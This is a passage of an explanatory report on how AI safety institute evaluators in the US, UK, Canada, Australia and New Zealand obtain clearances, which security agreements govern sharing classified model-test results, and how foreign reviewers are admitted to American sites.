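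An American security officer unfamiliar with the UK's Security Check (SC) clearance might assume from its name that it is a pre-employment check, equivalent to the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), and turn away an SC holder who was due to take part in a test. The test would go ahead without her, and UK AISI might wrongly conclude that Washington had become less willing to cooperate.

A better-informed officer might make a worse mistake by looking up SC, seeing that holders may have access to TOP SECRET assets, and registering her as Top Secret. She could then open the annex at any time for two weeks, even though SC doesn't require British investigators to interview her or her referees. The British rule allows only occasional, supervised access, but the officer's database entry would record a single level and omit both conditions.

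If the annex matters, UK AISI would do better to send a colleague with DV than to argue about what SC permits in the UK. It could also ask the Americans to move anything the SC holder needs from the annex into the Secret plan, if that wouldn't expose the source.

### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada is the easiest of the three to match with the US because it has kept the Confidential, Secret and Top Secret classification levels. Its Directive on Security Screening took effect in January 2025 and replaced a 2014 standard, so an equivalence chart that cites the older standard needs checking. The directive keeps the main distinction between reliability status, which is for Protected information and ordinary government work, and a security clearance, which is for classified information. A Secret clearance also covers Confidential material, so a Canadian evaluator won't have a separate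 Confidential clearance.

Canadian reliability status, like the BPSS, is not a security clearance, but it can involve more checks, such as a credit check. Canada's intelligence agencies use an enhanced form of Top Secret that can include a polygraph, which makes it closer to American practice than DV is. Those agencies also require citizenship, which Canadian screening generally does not. Applicants do need a history that officials can verify, typically ten years for a clearance. As in the UK, a Secret clearance in Canada doesn't prove that its holder is a citizen.

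Australia's clearance names are the least helpful. Negative Vetting 1 allows access to SECRET material, and Negative Vetting 2 allows access to TOP SECRET. "Negative vetting" originally meant looking for reasons to refuse someone, while "positive vetting" meant gathering evidence that the person could be trusted. An American reader could mistake "Negative Vetting" for a failed application. A British SC holder and an Australian with Negative Vetting 1 have roughly the same standing, but the British permission to see TOP SECRET material under supervision doesn't necessarily extend to the Australian.

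Australia is replacing its top-level clearance, Positive Vetting, with TOP SECRET-Privileged Access. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic intelligence agency, runs the new clearance, whereas the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency ran the old one. The change is not complete, since the vetting agency was still publishing vetting times for Positive Vetting in November 2026. A foreign host may therefore see either name and can treat both as the tier above Negative Vetting 2. Neither clearance by itself gives access to an American compartment.

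Australia normally requires citizenship for a clearance, and an agency has to justify any exception. Investigators must also be able to check an applicant's background, usually covering five years for Baseline and ten for the levels above it. UK AISI could put a foreign researcher forward for SC after two years in the UK, but the same researcher might wait much longer for a clearance in Australia.

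New Zealand still uses the CONFIDENTIAL classification and has a matching clearance. Its clearances are named after its classifications, including TOP SECRET SPECIAL, which is for compartmented intelligence. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service vets candidates and makes a recommendation, and the head of the employing agency decides. Both citizens and residents can qualify. Higher clearances require a longer history, from about five years for CONFIDENTIAL to about fifteen for TOP SECRET SPECIAL, which is more than the UK usually requires for DV.

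The UK would normally protect CONFIDENTIAL material as SECRET, but that doesn't make a New Zealand CONFIDENTIAL clearance equivalent to the UK's SC. Treating the two clearances as equivalent could give someone access to material they haven't been cleared to see, whereas giving a document extra protection doesn't carry that risk.

### How long vetting takes

The US publishes the most figures, but they are hard to compare with other countries'. According to the Performance Accountability Council's chart for January to March 2026, the whole process took 85 days for the tier that includes Secret and 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret. These figures cover the fastest 90% of cases across the government. The Top Secret tier took 220 days as recently as summer 2025. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that initial Top Secret cases took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025,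 so the improvement is new.

Contractors wait longer, on average 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. ClearanceJobs reported these averages from figures that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency presented with its data for April to June 2026. The averages include the slowest cases, which the old method left out, so ClearanceJobs rightly warns that the process has not necessarily slowed by the difference between these figures and earlier ones.

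But the change of method probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The council reports the investigation stage by both measures for April to June, at 67 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret-tier cases and 82 days for all of them. The contractors' largest delay comes later, when officials weigh the results. That stage averaged 126 days for Top Secret and 117 for Secret, so a manager may have to wait another four months after the investigation is finished.

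According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80% of people in vetting can start work before a final decision, because agencies make a preliminary one from partial checks. But permission to start work does not necessarily include access to classified material. The U.S. Intelligence Community tells applicants for posts at its agencies to expect a wait of nine to twelve months, and adds that an existing clearance may not shorten it.

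All the American numbers warrant some caution. GAO examined the statistics the government used to oversee clearances in mid-2024 and found inaccurate or incomplete data, including a calculation error by the main investigating agency. It also found that part of the opening stage was not measured.

British ministers won't give average clearance times. Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025) records that when an MP asked in November 2025 for the latest averages for CTC, SC and DV, Jarvis replied only that UK Security Vetting was meeting its targets. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) records that he said the same in April 2026 and argued that detailed figures could prejudice national security.

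The last targets with clear public numbers are in *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, published in January 2023 by the NAO, Parliament's spending auditor. They were to complete 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95. UK Security Vetting had been missing both targets since 2021, but its performance has since recovered, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). A 2024 written answer on Parallel Parliament still used 95 days for DV renewals, but ministers review the targets regularly and may have changed them.

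Other British sources suggest that applicants should allow more time. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?* tells its applicants that 75% of cases take no more than 38 calendar days, but gives no date or clearance level for that figure. The Institute for Government warns that DV can take over six months.

Of the other three countries, Australia is the most open about vetting times. Its vetting agency, AGSVA, reported median times for the year to 26 November 2026 of 21 business days for Baseline, 70 for Negative Vetting 1, 105 for Negative Vetting 2 and 184 for Positive Vetting. Priority Positive Vetting cases took 84 business days. The median wait is therefore about 14 weeks for SECRET (Negative Vetting 1) and 21 weeks for TOP SECRET (Negative Vetting 2).

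SC is probably the quickest route to secret-level material in the three countries with usable figures. The British target of 25 days is five weeks even if it counts working days, compared with about twelve weeks for the American Secret tier. The gap is much smaller at the top level, where 95 working days would be 19 weeks and the American Top Secret tier takes about 21.

These clearance times are all long compared with model testing, where even the US government asks for no more than 30 days with a model before release. An institute that starts vetting an evaluator only when a model arrives might, with luck, get SC clearance in time, but it has almost no chance of getting DV. It has to decide months ahead which staff may need to read an ally's classified results, and apply for their clearances then. British rules allow this only if a sponsor confirms that the role requires the clearance,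 so the institute may have to make the clearance a job requirement before it knows which model the evaluator will test.

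## Finding the agreement that covers the exchange

An evaluator with a high enough clearance also needs an agreement under which her government can vouch for her and promise to protect what she reads. The five countries don't seem to have a single treaty for this. The New Zealand Defence Force (2026), asked whether the name "Five Eyes" came from a new agreement among the five, replied that it just describes a group of countries that cooperate closely. Classified information mostly moves between them under bilateral agreements, so the evaluator has to find the one that covers the two countries involved and the kind of material she needs.

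As far as the public record shows, none of these agreements makes a clearance from one country automatically valid in another. Some let a government rely on an ally's vetting instead of repeating it, but one official still has to request access and another has to grant it.

### The US–UK agreement of 1961

The most important agreement for AI testing is the General Security Agreement between the US and the UK, dated 14 April 1961. It was secret for decades. According to Hansard (2000), a defence minister told an MP that it was still classified and that both governments would have to consent before he could release it. The State Department disclosed the text after the campaign group Privacy International and a Yale law clinic sued for records in 2017.

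Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes the main clauses of the 1961 agreement. It mentions but doesn't quote amendments from 1983 and 1984 and a 2003 implementing arrangement between the two defence ministries. The 1961 text is therefore a better guide to the principles than to current procedure, which an evaluator should ask her security officer about.

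The agreement applies to all classified information that passes between the two governments, so it should cover civilian bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI as well as the armed forces.

Suppose a US agency tests a new model's hacking ability and writes a Secret annex about the software flaws the model found. If the Americans share the annex with UK AISI, the agreement that covers the exchange limits what the British may do with it.

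### Protection, use and third countries

The UK must give the annex a classification at least as protective as the American one, so a US Secret annex becomes UK SECRET. Under the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), staff may discuss the annex only in secure areas, never on an ordinary phone, and must lock it in an approved container or keep it in a specially protected room. UK AISI's testers presumably couldn't paste the annex's examples into a model running on a company's servers, since that would send classified material outside approved systems.

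The annex keeps its American marking. If UK AISI adds its own classified findings, it can mark the combined document as both American and British. The British also need American approval before copying Top Secret material.

Unclassified chapters come with conditions too. British staff treat another government's unclassified material as OFFICIAL and may not publish it or pass it to a third party without the originator's specific permission. The UK expects the same of allies who receive its OFFICIAL documents. An evaluator who gets an unclassified CAISI report directly from CAISI therefore shouldn't assume she can quote it in public.

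The UK may use the annex only for the purpose the US supplied it for. If the US sent it so that the two institutes could compare test methods, UK AISI would probably need permission before using it to advise ministers on whether to inspect the developer. The institutes would benefit from agreeing on a fairly broad purpose at the start, because testers often can't predict which finding will matter.

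The agreement also includes originator control, so the UK needs US consent before giving the annex to a third government. Canada, Australia and New Zealand count as third governments here, even though each has its own security agreement with the US.

The two countries have handled this more flexibly in the past. The US State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* contains rules that their representatives approved in January 1950. Britain and Canada could exchange most American classified military information without asking Washington, but complete American documents only in exceptional circumstances. For Australia, New Zealand and four other Commonwealth countries, the US and the UK approved "releasable" projects in advance. Britain could then share American information within those projects and report periodically on what it had released.

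Those rules predate the 1961 agreement and cover only military information, so an evaluator can't rely on them today. But they show that governments can consent to a whole project without reviewing every document.

They also covered who must consent to sharing information when both countries did the work, a question that joint model tests raise. Information from a joint US-UK project counted as "combined", and a joint board normally had to agree unanimously before a third country could have it. American information didn't become combined just because the US had shared it with the UK. If CAISI and UK AISI run a classified test together, they should probably settle who owns the results before they start.

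Privacy International worries mainly that governments have also applied the consent rule to their own oversight bodies. New Zealand had this problem during its inquiry into Operation Burnham, a military raid in Afghanistan. According to *A "secret" that wasn't* (2025), a post on the New Zealand political blog No Right Turn, it emerged in 2018 that the US could veto the release of key evidence under a security agreement between the two countries. A parliamentary committee that wanted to know whether UK AISI had missed a danger might have the same problem with an American annex.

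### Company secrets and contractors

The annex might describe how a developer's safeguards work. In the letters that accompanied the 1961 agreement, the governments promised to respect private rights in the information they exchange, including trade secrets. So the British may not use the developer's secrets as they like just because the Americans chose to share the annex. But the clause doesn't specify whether the developer must consent before its government shares them.

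The *Agreement for Defence and Security Cooperation* (2025), a newer treaty between Britain and Australia, is more explicit. It gives neither government authority to release or use information covered by intellectual property rights until the owner authorises it in writing. The treaty was not in force when the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published it, but it is a useful template for AI institutes because almost everything they exchange about an AI model will include something that belongs to a company.

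The 1961 agreement also has an Industrial Security Annex, which covers contractors. It generally requires classified material to travel only through representatives whom the governments have designated. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies the same rule to American contractors today, according to its *International Transfers*. A CAISI contractor couldn't send the classified annex directly to a colleague in London, even if both had the right clearances and the US had approved the release.

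An exception applies to firms with owners in the other country. The UK may give its classified material directly to an American-owned firm in Britain if the firm has a "reciprocal security clearance" and British policy allows the release. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent, might qualify if it held that clearance. But the clearance covers the company and wouldn't by itself entitle any of its staff to read the material.

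Firms owned or controlled by companies from a third country are normally ineligible for classified contracts, though the government releasing the information can make exceptions. UK AISI should therefore check who owns an outside testing company before planning to use it for anything involving American secrets.

### Clearances, visits and losses

Privacy International quotes no clause on individual clearances, visits or lost documents, but other official documents show how the two countries deal with them.

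In a diplomatic note about arms-export rules, the US government wrote that employees with suitable British clearances "may be given access" to classified American defence articles, in accordance with the 1961 agreement. The US is thus willing to rely on British vetting, though the word "may" leaves it free to refuse access.

The US and UK governments' *Implementing Arrangement Pursuant to the Treaty Concerning Defense Trade Cooperation* goes further by setting conditions for access to American defence articles that companies export under that 2007 treaty. Apart from serving members of the British armed forces, people must have at least a UK Security Check (SC) and a need to know. They do not need a second, American investigation. But if someone has, for example, close ties to a country of concern, the two governments consult, and the person gets no access until both agree.

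This agreement is probably the closest the US and the UK come to automatic recognition, but it won't help most evaluators. It applies to defence articles for approved military and security purposes, and a commercial AI model isn't ordinarily a defence article.

For other classified material, the evaluator still needs a security assurance from her own government. If the British have to vet her first, their guide requires the foreign security authority to explain officially why she needs it. She must have SC even for foreign material marked Confidential, so a member of UK AISI's Misuse Red Team with only a Counter-Terrorist Check couldn't read a Confidential version of the annex.

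A visit to discuss the annex usually needs its own approval, which the host country's security authorities can refuse.

If the annex goes missing, UK AISI must investigate. It must also report any actual or suspected compromise to the UK National Security Authority, the Cabinet Office team responsible for protecting other countries' classified information. These duties would presumably also apply if an AI agent copied part of the annex out of a test environment. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a damaging disclosure of another state's confidential information can be a crime.

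All these rules deal with whether the British will protect the annex. The Americans also have to decide whether they want the British to have it. The Defense Security Cooperation University's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a Pentagon textbook, separates the two questions, since officials must find both that access is in the US's interest and that the recipient can and will protect the information. A security agreement helps a lot in deciding whether the information will be protected, but hardly at all in deciding whether access is in the US's interest.

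There is also some historical evidence that the 1961 agreement didn't make sharing automatic. In July 2003, President Bush and Tony Blair exchanged letters promising to make it easier for "appropriately-cleared" American and British personnel to share sensitive information, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on U.S.-U.K. Exchange of Defense-Related Information* (2003). They probably wouldn't have needed to do this if a British clearance already gave access to American files.

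### The other six pairs

The US and the UK each have their own arrangements with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The American ones look more useful to civilian AI institutes than the British ones, which mainly cover defence and contractors.

| Countries | Known agreement or arrangement | What it means for an AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | A bilateral security agreement | Canada requires separate approval before its contractors disclose anything |
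| US and Australia | A security of information agreement | Australia still decides each release separately |
| US and New Zealand | A 1952 agreement, amended in 1961 and 1982 | It covers all classified information, but the agreement is itself classified |
| UK and Canada | An industrial security arrangement | It may not cover exchanges between civilian institutes |
| UK and Australia | A 2018 arrangement between the defence ministries | It covers only defence information |
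| UK and New Zealand | None on the UK's public list | The institutes would have to ask their security authorities |

New Zealand's agreement with the US shows why scope matters. According to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Unclassified summary of the General Security of Information Agreement* (2022), the 1952 version covered only military information and barred disclosure outside the two countries' militaries, which would have excluded a civilian AI evaluator. The 1961 amendments extended the agreement to all classified information, and it is still in force.

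The agreement is classified SECRET, so the New Zealand evaluator may be bound by a text she can't read. The No Right Turn blogger spent seven years trying to get a copy from the ministry, then found that the State Department had released the 1961 amendments in January 2018. The amendments are much like the American agreements with the other Five Eyes countries, which were already public.

Canada describes its agreements in more detail. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International security*, a chapter of the government's manual for contractors, explains that they normally set out which classification levels are equivalent and how governments exchange security assurances, arrange visits and deal with losses. But a contractor still needs official approval before giving information to a foreign body. The review can take several months, so if the information concerns a model that its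 developer plans to release in 30 days, approval could come after the release.

Canadian contractors also need written permission to send Protected information abroad. Officials can sometimes make a special arrangement for Protected A or B information that no agreement covers. If Canada's AI institute follows similar rules, it may need time to clear material that an American colleague would consider only company-confidential.

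The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security of Information Agreements / Arrangements (SIAs)* (2024) lists agreements with all four other Five Eyes countries. It warns that an agreement does not provide "blanket approval" to release classified information.

Australia comes closest to general recognition of Five Eyes clearances. AGSVA's *Security Clearances for Non Australian Citizens* (2024) explains that an employer can ask the vetting agency to recognise a clearance from another Five Eyes country or transfer it to an Australian one. The employer must first waive the requirement for Australian citizenship, which takes a risk assessment and an "exceptional business case". AGSVA then checks the clearance with the country that issued it. The waiver applies only to that job, and the employer must review it every year.

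Foreigners who visit Australia on defence business have a simpler option. AGSVA can recognise their clearances for up to 12 months if their country has a security agreement with Australia and confirms the clearance level. An evaluator from UK AISI who visited Australia's AI institute probably wouldn't be on defence business, so she might have to use the slower process even for a short stay.

These procedures largely clarify ClearanceJobs' claim that the Five Eyes have agreed to accept each other's vetting. Australia can reuse a British or American investigation, which may save months, but a foreign clearance alone doesn't give anyone access to classified information at an Australian ministry.

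The UK's arrangements with Australia, Canada and New Zealand are the hardest to identify. British rules distinguish general security agreements, which are treaties that apply across government, from defence arrangements, which cover only defence information. The British guide lists general security agreements with eight countries in force in March 2020, including Bulgaria and Japan but no Five Eyes country. The list is incomplete, because it omits the 1961 agreement with the US, and the UK may have other agreements that it doesn't publicise.

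The main known arrangement between the UK and Australia is the 2018 one between their defence ministries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information* (2024) extended the handling rules for less sensitive material to two more Australian bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. The notice also treats Australian PROTECTED material as equivalent to British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, so a British supplier's staff need only basic recruitment checks to read it, whereas Australians normally need a clearance for regular access.

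That is convenient for defence suppliers, but it doesn't obviously help UK AISI send a classified report to its Australian counterpart, since neither is part of a defence ministry. The 2024 treaty wouldn't solve this on its own. It lists artificial intelligence as an area for cooperation between the two countries through AUKUS, their security partnership with the US, but it relies on the 2018 arrangement or another applicable agreement to protect classified information.

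The UK and Canada also have an arrangement for industry, which the British government last updated in April 2024 (*Canada/UK industrial security arrangement*). It covers classified and protected information, but because it is for industry, it may not apply when one civilian institute sends the other a report.

The UK Government Security Group's *Exchanging classified information internationally* confirms that the UK National Security Authority sets the policy for sharing classified information with other countries. UK AISI should ask the Authority which agreement applies before promising a classified report to the Australian, Canadian or New Zealand government.

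### Why the signals intelligence agreement is not enough

"The Five Eyes agreement" often means UKUSA, which the US and Britain signed in March 1946. It governs signals intelligence, mostly intercepted communications. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to RNZ's *NZ part of 'Five Eyes' alliance* (2010). The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* explains that later appendices set out how the arrangements apply to those three countries.

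UKUSA makes sharing the default, while an ordinary security agreement like the 1961 one only protects whatever the two governments choose to exchange. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes a version of UKUSA from the 1950s under which the partners share raw intercepts and finished reports "continuously, currently and without request". They also share their methods and techniques, though either side can exclude particular subjects.

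Working for one of the five governments doesn't by itself entitle an AI evaluator to use this default. UKUSA is a partnership between signals intelligence agencies, and Britain's is GCHQ. UK AISI isn't part of GCHQ, and a model's score on a biology test isn't signals intelligence.

Cyber evaluations are a harder case because finding software flaws is also useful for spying. The NSA runs the US government's classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and GCHQ could plausibly argue that some of the results concern signals intelligence methods and that the NSA should share them. Reports on how foreign hackers use AI might also reach GCHQ under UKUSA. UK AISI still wouldn't have a right to see any of this material, and GCHQ would normally need the NSA's consent before using it for a new purpose. This may be why British evaluators sometimes find that someone else in their government already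 has the American results they want.

The signals intelligence agencies don't give each other's staff unlimited access either. Under a 2015 NSA directive, allied staff may use only databases that contain information marked as releasable to their country, or that can hide the rest from them. Allied staff inside the NSA work under its director's control. Kim and Perlin also describe an undated NSA paper about a British official who had lobbied to put a GCHQ employee in a particular NSA post. The NSA refused because the job would have revealed operations it didn't share with Britain. Since even the closest partnership among the five countries has limits like these, an AI institute's staff are unlikely to get access to every file just by holding a clearance.

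### The AI partnerships

The AI institutes also have their own cooperation agreements. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and transfer staff, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. This is almost exactly what an allied evaluator wants, but the brief announcement doesn't mention classified information or whether the agreement is legally binding.

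The partnership is also an agreement between two institutes, so it can't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to provide a model. The institutes' ability to "share model access" must therefore depend on the developer's consent. If CAISI has promised a company that nobody else will use its unreleased model, the partnership doesn't release CAISI from that promise.

The AI partnership has no known provision for classified material, but this matters less because the 1961 agreement already covers everything classified that passes between the two governments. In another cooperation treaty with the US, the UK government explicitly agreed to handle all classified information and equipment under the 1961 agreement. A similar sentence in the AI partnership would still have helped evaluators know which rules to follow, though it wouldn't have given them access to anything.

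It isn't clear whether the 2024 partnership is still formally in effect. Both institutes have since changed their names and priorities, though they were still publishing together in July 2026. Even if the partnership was in effect that September, it didn't stop the White House from reportedly asking companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

The UK and Canada renewed a similar partnership on 13 October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do, what risks they pose and how to evaluate them. They committed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement places no duty on developers.

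The UK and Canadian governments plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. This suggests that they expect to share some classified or otherwise sensitive findings, but they didn't name the channels or the agreement that would protect the material. That omission is more serious than in the American case because the known security arrangement between the UK and Canada is an industrial one. The existing channels may also run between intelligence agencies, in which case an institute's staff would depend on those agencies to pass on the material.

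The consent rules could also restrict a staff exchange. Canada's manual bars contractors from showing a third country's information to anyone with a foreign clearance unless the third country approves in writing. If the same rule applied inside the Canadian institute, a British evaluator on secondment in Ottawa couldn't read an American annex there without the US government's written approval, even if the Americans had already shown it to her in London.

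## Getting a foreign reviewer admitted, step by step

If an agreement covers the exchange, an evaluator from UK AISI with the right clearance can ask to read a classified American report. The Americans then have to decide whether to release the report to the UK and whether to let her into the building where they keep it. Different offices usually make these decisions, and she needs both approvals.

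The Defense Department's procedure is the best guide to what an AI evaluator should expect, because the department has published the most detail and handles so many foreign visitors. The Defense Security Cooperation University says the department and its contractors receive over 230,000 a year. Their visits transfer more classified military information and other restricted information than all other channels combined. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has separate rules for its own buildings.

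### From the request to the reading room

For a one-off visit to a Defense Department site, the steps are roughly these.

| Step | Responsible office | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the need | UK AISI and an American host | The purpose given in the visit request, with a named US contact |
| 2. Confirm the clearance | UK AISI's security officer, then a British security authority | A security assurance, which the visit request normally carries |
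| 3. Decide on disclosure | The foreign disclosure office of the agency that produced the report | A written disclosure authorisation |
| 4. Approve the visit | A Defense Visit Office | An approval with disclosure instructions |
| 5. Add any SCI access | The agency that controls the compartment | An access approval for each compartment |
| 6. Prepare for her arrival | The host and its security staff | A room booking, any computer account and instructions for the escort |

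A British evaluator first needs an American sponsor as well as a British one. UK AISI can explain why its evaluator needs the report, but the visit must also support an actual or potential US government programme. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, last updated in April 2026, a British visitor who wants to see classified material must name a contact in the Defense Department, unless they are visiting an American company that already has an export licence or similar approval.

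If her American colleagues are vague when she proposes a visit, they may not be allowed to encourage her yet. The US Navy's training command, NETC (2025), for example, forbids its staff to commit to hosting foreigners who have invited themselves until the responsible office approves the visit.

She then fills in most of an electronic Request for Visit, and UK AISI's security officer confirms that her clearance is valid for the whole trip. For defence staff and contractors, the form then goes to the International Visits Control Office (IVCO), a team in the Ministry of Defence, which sends it to the British Embassy in Washington. IVCO doesn't normally handle trips by government staff to government sites. The ministry's guidance doesn't name the office that does, so UK AISI should ask the UK National Security Authority well before it has anyone to send.

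The foreign disclosure decision is probably the hardest step. The authority to make it belongs first to the head of the agency that produced the report, and a foreign disclosure officer usually exercises it. For classified military information, the officer may agree only if all of these conditions hold:

- Disclosure fits US foreign policy and security aims.
- A leak would not put America's military position at unreasonable risk.
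- The UK will protect the information about as well as the US does (the 1961 agreement helps to show this).
- The US will gain at least as much as it gives away.
- The disclosure goes no further than its purpose requires.

The last two should influence how UK AISI writes its request. It is more likely to get access if it offers something in return, such as its own unpublished findings on the same model, and asks for one annex instead of the whole report.

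A classified list also sets the highest classification level that each country may receive in each category of military information. If the annex is above the UK's limit, the officer must refuse unless an interagency committee, the defence secretary or the deputy secretary grants an exception. Even if the annex is within the limit, the officer needs the consent of any other agency whose information is in it. Intelligence findings may come under different disclosure policies.

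The embassy enters the visit request in the Foreign Visits System, which sends it to one of four visit offices. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have one, and the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the fourth for the rest of the department. The visit office asks the host's foreign disclosure office for its view, so the request can prompt the disclosure decision if nobody has made it yet.

If the visit office approves the request, the evaluator may see the information the approval specifies. If it denies the request, she can still come, but her hosts may not show her the information covered by the request. The office can also answer "not sponsored", which means it found no government programme behind the visit and made no decision. She may then still see the information if the host has an export licence or another authorisation.

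Officials at the site must make their own checks under the Department of Defense's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005). They must confirm that the right authority has cleared the information for release and that the visitor needs to know it, and they must approve the time, place and security measures. The directive is still in use. *Foreign National (FN) Administrative Controls* (June 2026), a department security checklist republished on the website STIG Viewer, refers to it.

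The directive requires the NSA to set up its own system for foreign visitors, so the department's usual route and lead times may not apply to NSA visits. This is awkward for allied evaluators because the NSA produces the classified scores for new models' hacking abilities.

An approved visitor may normally look and listen but not take documents away. To leave with a copy, she needs courier orders and an approval that specifically covers documents. Her own notes on a Secret annex would presumably be Secret too, so she should ask beforehand how they will get to London.

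The fifth step applies only if the report contains SCI. That would rule out an evaluator with only SC, and even a colleague with DV and the right approvals could read the material only in an accredited room. The published lead times for visits don't include this step, so UK AISI would be wise to arrange SCI access for a few people in advance.

Finally, the host finds a suitable room and someone to escort her. A computer account is harder to arrange because the 2005 directive limits her to information the US has authorised for release to her government, and a classified network is likely to hold a lot of other material. If she needs only one annex, a printed copy in a supervised room is probably easier.

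### Contractors, agencies and developers

The rules also depend on who runs the building. A contractor with cleared premises follows the US industrial security rule, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR part 117. The visitor's embassy sends her request to the US government, as it would for a visit to an agency, but the contractor can turn her down even if the government approves. If the government denies the request, it must explain why to both the British and the contractor. The contractor may still receive her but discuss only public information.

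The contractor must keep classified material in its own custody while she reads it, and must not tell her how much access the government has approved or what limits apply. She could therefore spend a day at the site without learning that her hosts had the annex but weren't allowed to show it to her. Before she flies, UK AISI should at least ask the approving agency whether the approval covers the annex.

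*International security requirements*, a section of part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires a contractor to make sure that any foreign national attending a classified meeting has the appropriate export licence, disclosure authority and security assurance on file. The licence is a separate requirement because it covers controlled technology, whoever owns it.

Government sponsorship can remove the need for a separate licence. DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations* explains that approval of a sponsored visit already specifies what the contractor may disclose, so the licence is mainly a problem for visits that no US agency sponsors. But a contractor can't use an approved visit to avoid licensing for its own commercial projects.

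Part 117 doesn't limit a government agency's power to give someone access to its own classified information. The agency instead follows presidential orders and disclosure policies, and usually has its own visitor rules, which vary a lot between agencies. At Berkeley Lab, an Energy Department laboratory, requests may take around 21 calendar days even for visitors from countries that aren't on the department's sensitive list, according to the lab's *Site Access for Foreign National Visitors*.

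The Department of Commerce can admit a foreign reviewer much faster. Its *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021), which applies to CAISI, divides foreigners into "visitors", who have access for up to 14 days in any 12 months, and "guests", who have access for longer. A CAISI host has to give only one business day's notice for a visitor, but 30 calendar days' notice for a guest, who must also pass criminal record, terrorism and immigration checks. The host must be a US citizen, and must escort visitors or keep them under observation, except in areas that the security office has opened to visitors.

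Time in the department's buildings, on its non-public computer systems and in its non-public activities all counts toward the 14 days. An evaluator who spent two weeks at CAISI in March and got a remote account in June would become a guest. Tests that UK AISI runs in London under its partnership with CAISI probably don't count, because the order excludes what a foreign body does in its own country under such an agreement.

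One business day's notice is enough to get the reviewer into the building, but her host must take all reasonable steps to keep her away from classified and company-confidential material unless the owner of the information has authorised the disclosure in writing. So even at CAISI she may need written authorisation from both the developer and the agency that wrote the classified annex, and possibly an export licence.

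A developer with no cleared premises can't host a classified discussion. If the evaluator needs to go through the annex with the developer's engineers, they must meet at a government site or a cleared contractor's, and the engineers will need clearances too. For an unclassified visit to the developer's office, she needs the company's agreement and any export licence the law requires, but not a Request for Visit or a security assurance.

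### Four routes compared

| Route | How long it lasts | Notice | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off visit | Normally under 30 days | 30 working days, by the British figure | Someone who needs one document or test |
| Recurring visit approval | Up to a year | The same for the first request | Someone who returns often to work on one subject |
| Secondment, exchange or liaison post | Months or longer | 90 days for a liaison officer, 30 for a guest at Commerce | Someone who will work inside an agency |
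| Limited Access Authorization | One contract or project | No published total, but likely to be months | A foreign expert who works for a US contractor |

A recurring approval would suit UK AISI best if it expects to test models with the Americans regularly. The evaluator could return as often as she liked within the year, but only to the sites and for the subject in the original request. UK AISI should describe the subject fairly broadly, for example as cyber tests of unreleased models, because it can't name models it doesn't yet know about. Disclosure officers would still have to approve anything the original approval didn't cover. Under part 117, American contractors with a recurring approval for a foreign site can arrange each trip with five working days' notice, and a British visitor might hope for something similar.

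The Defense Department's exchange posts are only for staff of foreign defence ministries and armed forces, so someone from UK AISI wouldn't qualify. Each assignment also requires a legally binding international agreement, and each exchange post requires a job description and written guidance on what the person may see. An exchange officer works for the host and may not represent her own government. A liaison officer does represent her government, but the department's definition also covers only defence officials.

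An exchange or liaison post doesn't entitle the holder to see more than a visitor could, and the department won't make exceptions to its disclosure policy for these officers. Exchange officers can read or hear about specific classified information but can't keep it.

CAISI is a more likely host for a UK AISI secondee. She would presumably count as a guest, since CAISI employs only US citizens. A guest with the right credentials may move around her assigned work area without an escort during business hours. But her host would still need written permission before showing her anything classified or proprietary.

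The Limited Access Authorization for foreign experts is narrower than it looks. Part 117 allows one only if no suitable American is readily available. Besides anything above Secret, it excludes:

- intelligence information and communications security information;
- the special categories of nuclear weapons data;
- anything the US hasn't cleared for release to the person's own country;
- classified information from a third government;
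- NATO information, unless the person comes from a NATO country and meets extra conditions.

These exclusions would rule out much of the classified material in AI testing. An annex about a foreign hacking group would probably count as intelligence, and a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might rely on the excluded nuclear data.

The process is also slow. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the contractor must first get a written disclosure decision or an export licence, then submit a form endorsed by a senior official responsible for the contract. After DCSA approves the application, the foreigner goes through the same tier of investigation as an applicant for Top Secret, which typically takes months. The authorisation ends with the project, and moving to another contractor requires a new justification.

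A serving British official probably can't use this route, because a Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer (2026) restricts it to people who don't represent a foreign government. The checklist also rules out interim access while applicants wait for authorisation. The route would better suit a British researcher who works for an American testing company, but a cleared US citizen would still have to keep continuous control of the classified material, according to a related checklist on STIG Viewer (2026).

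### A worked case with 30 days to go

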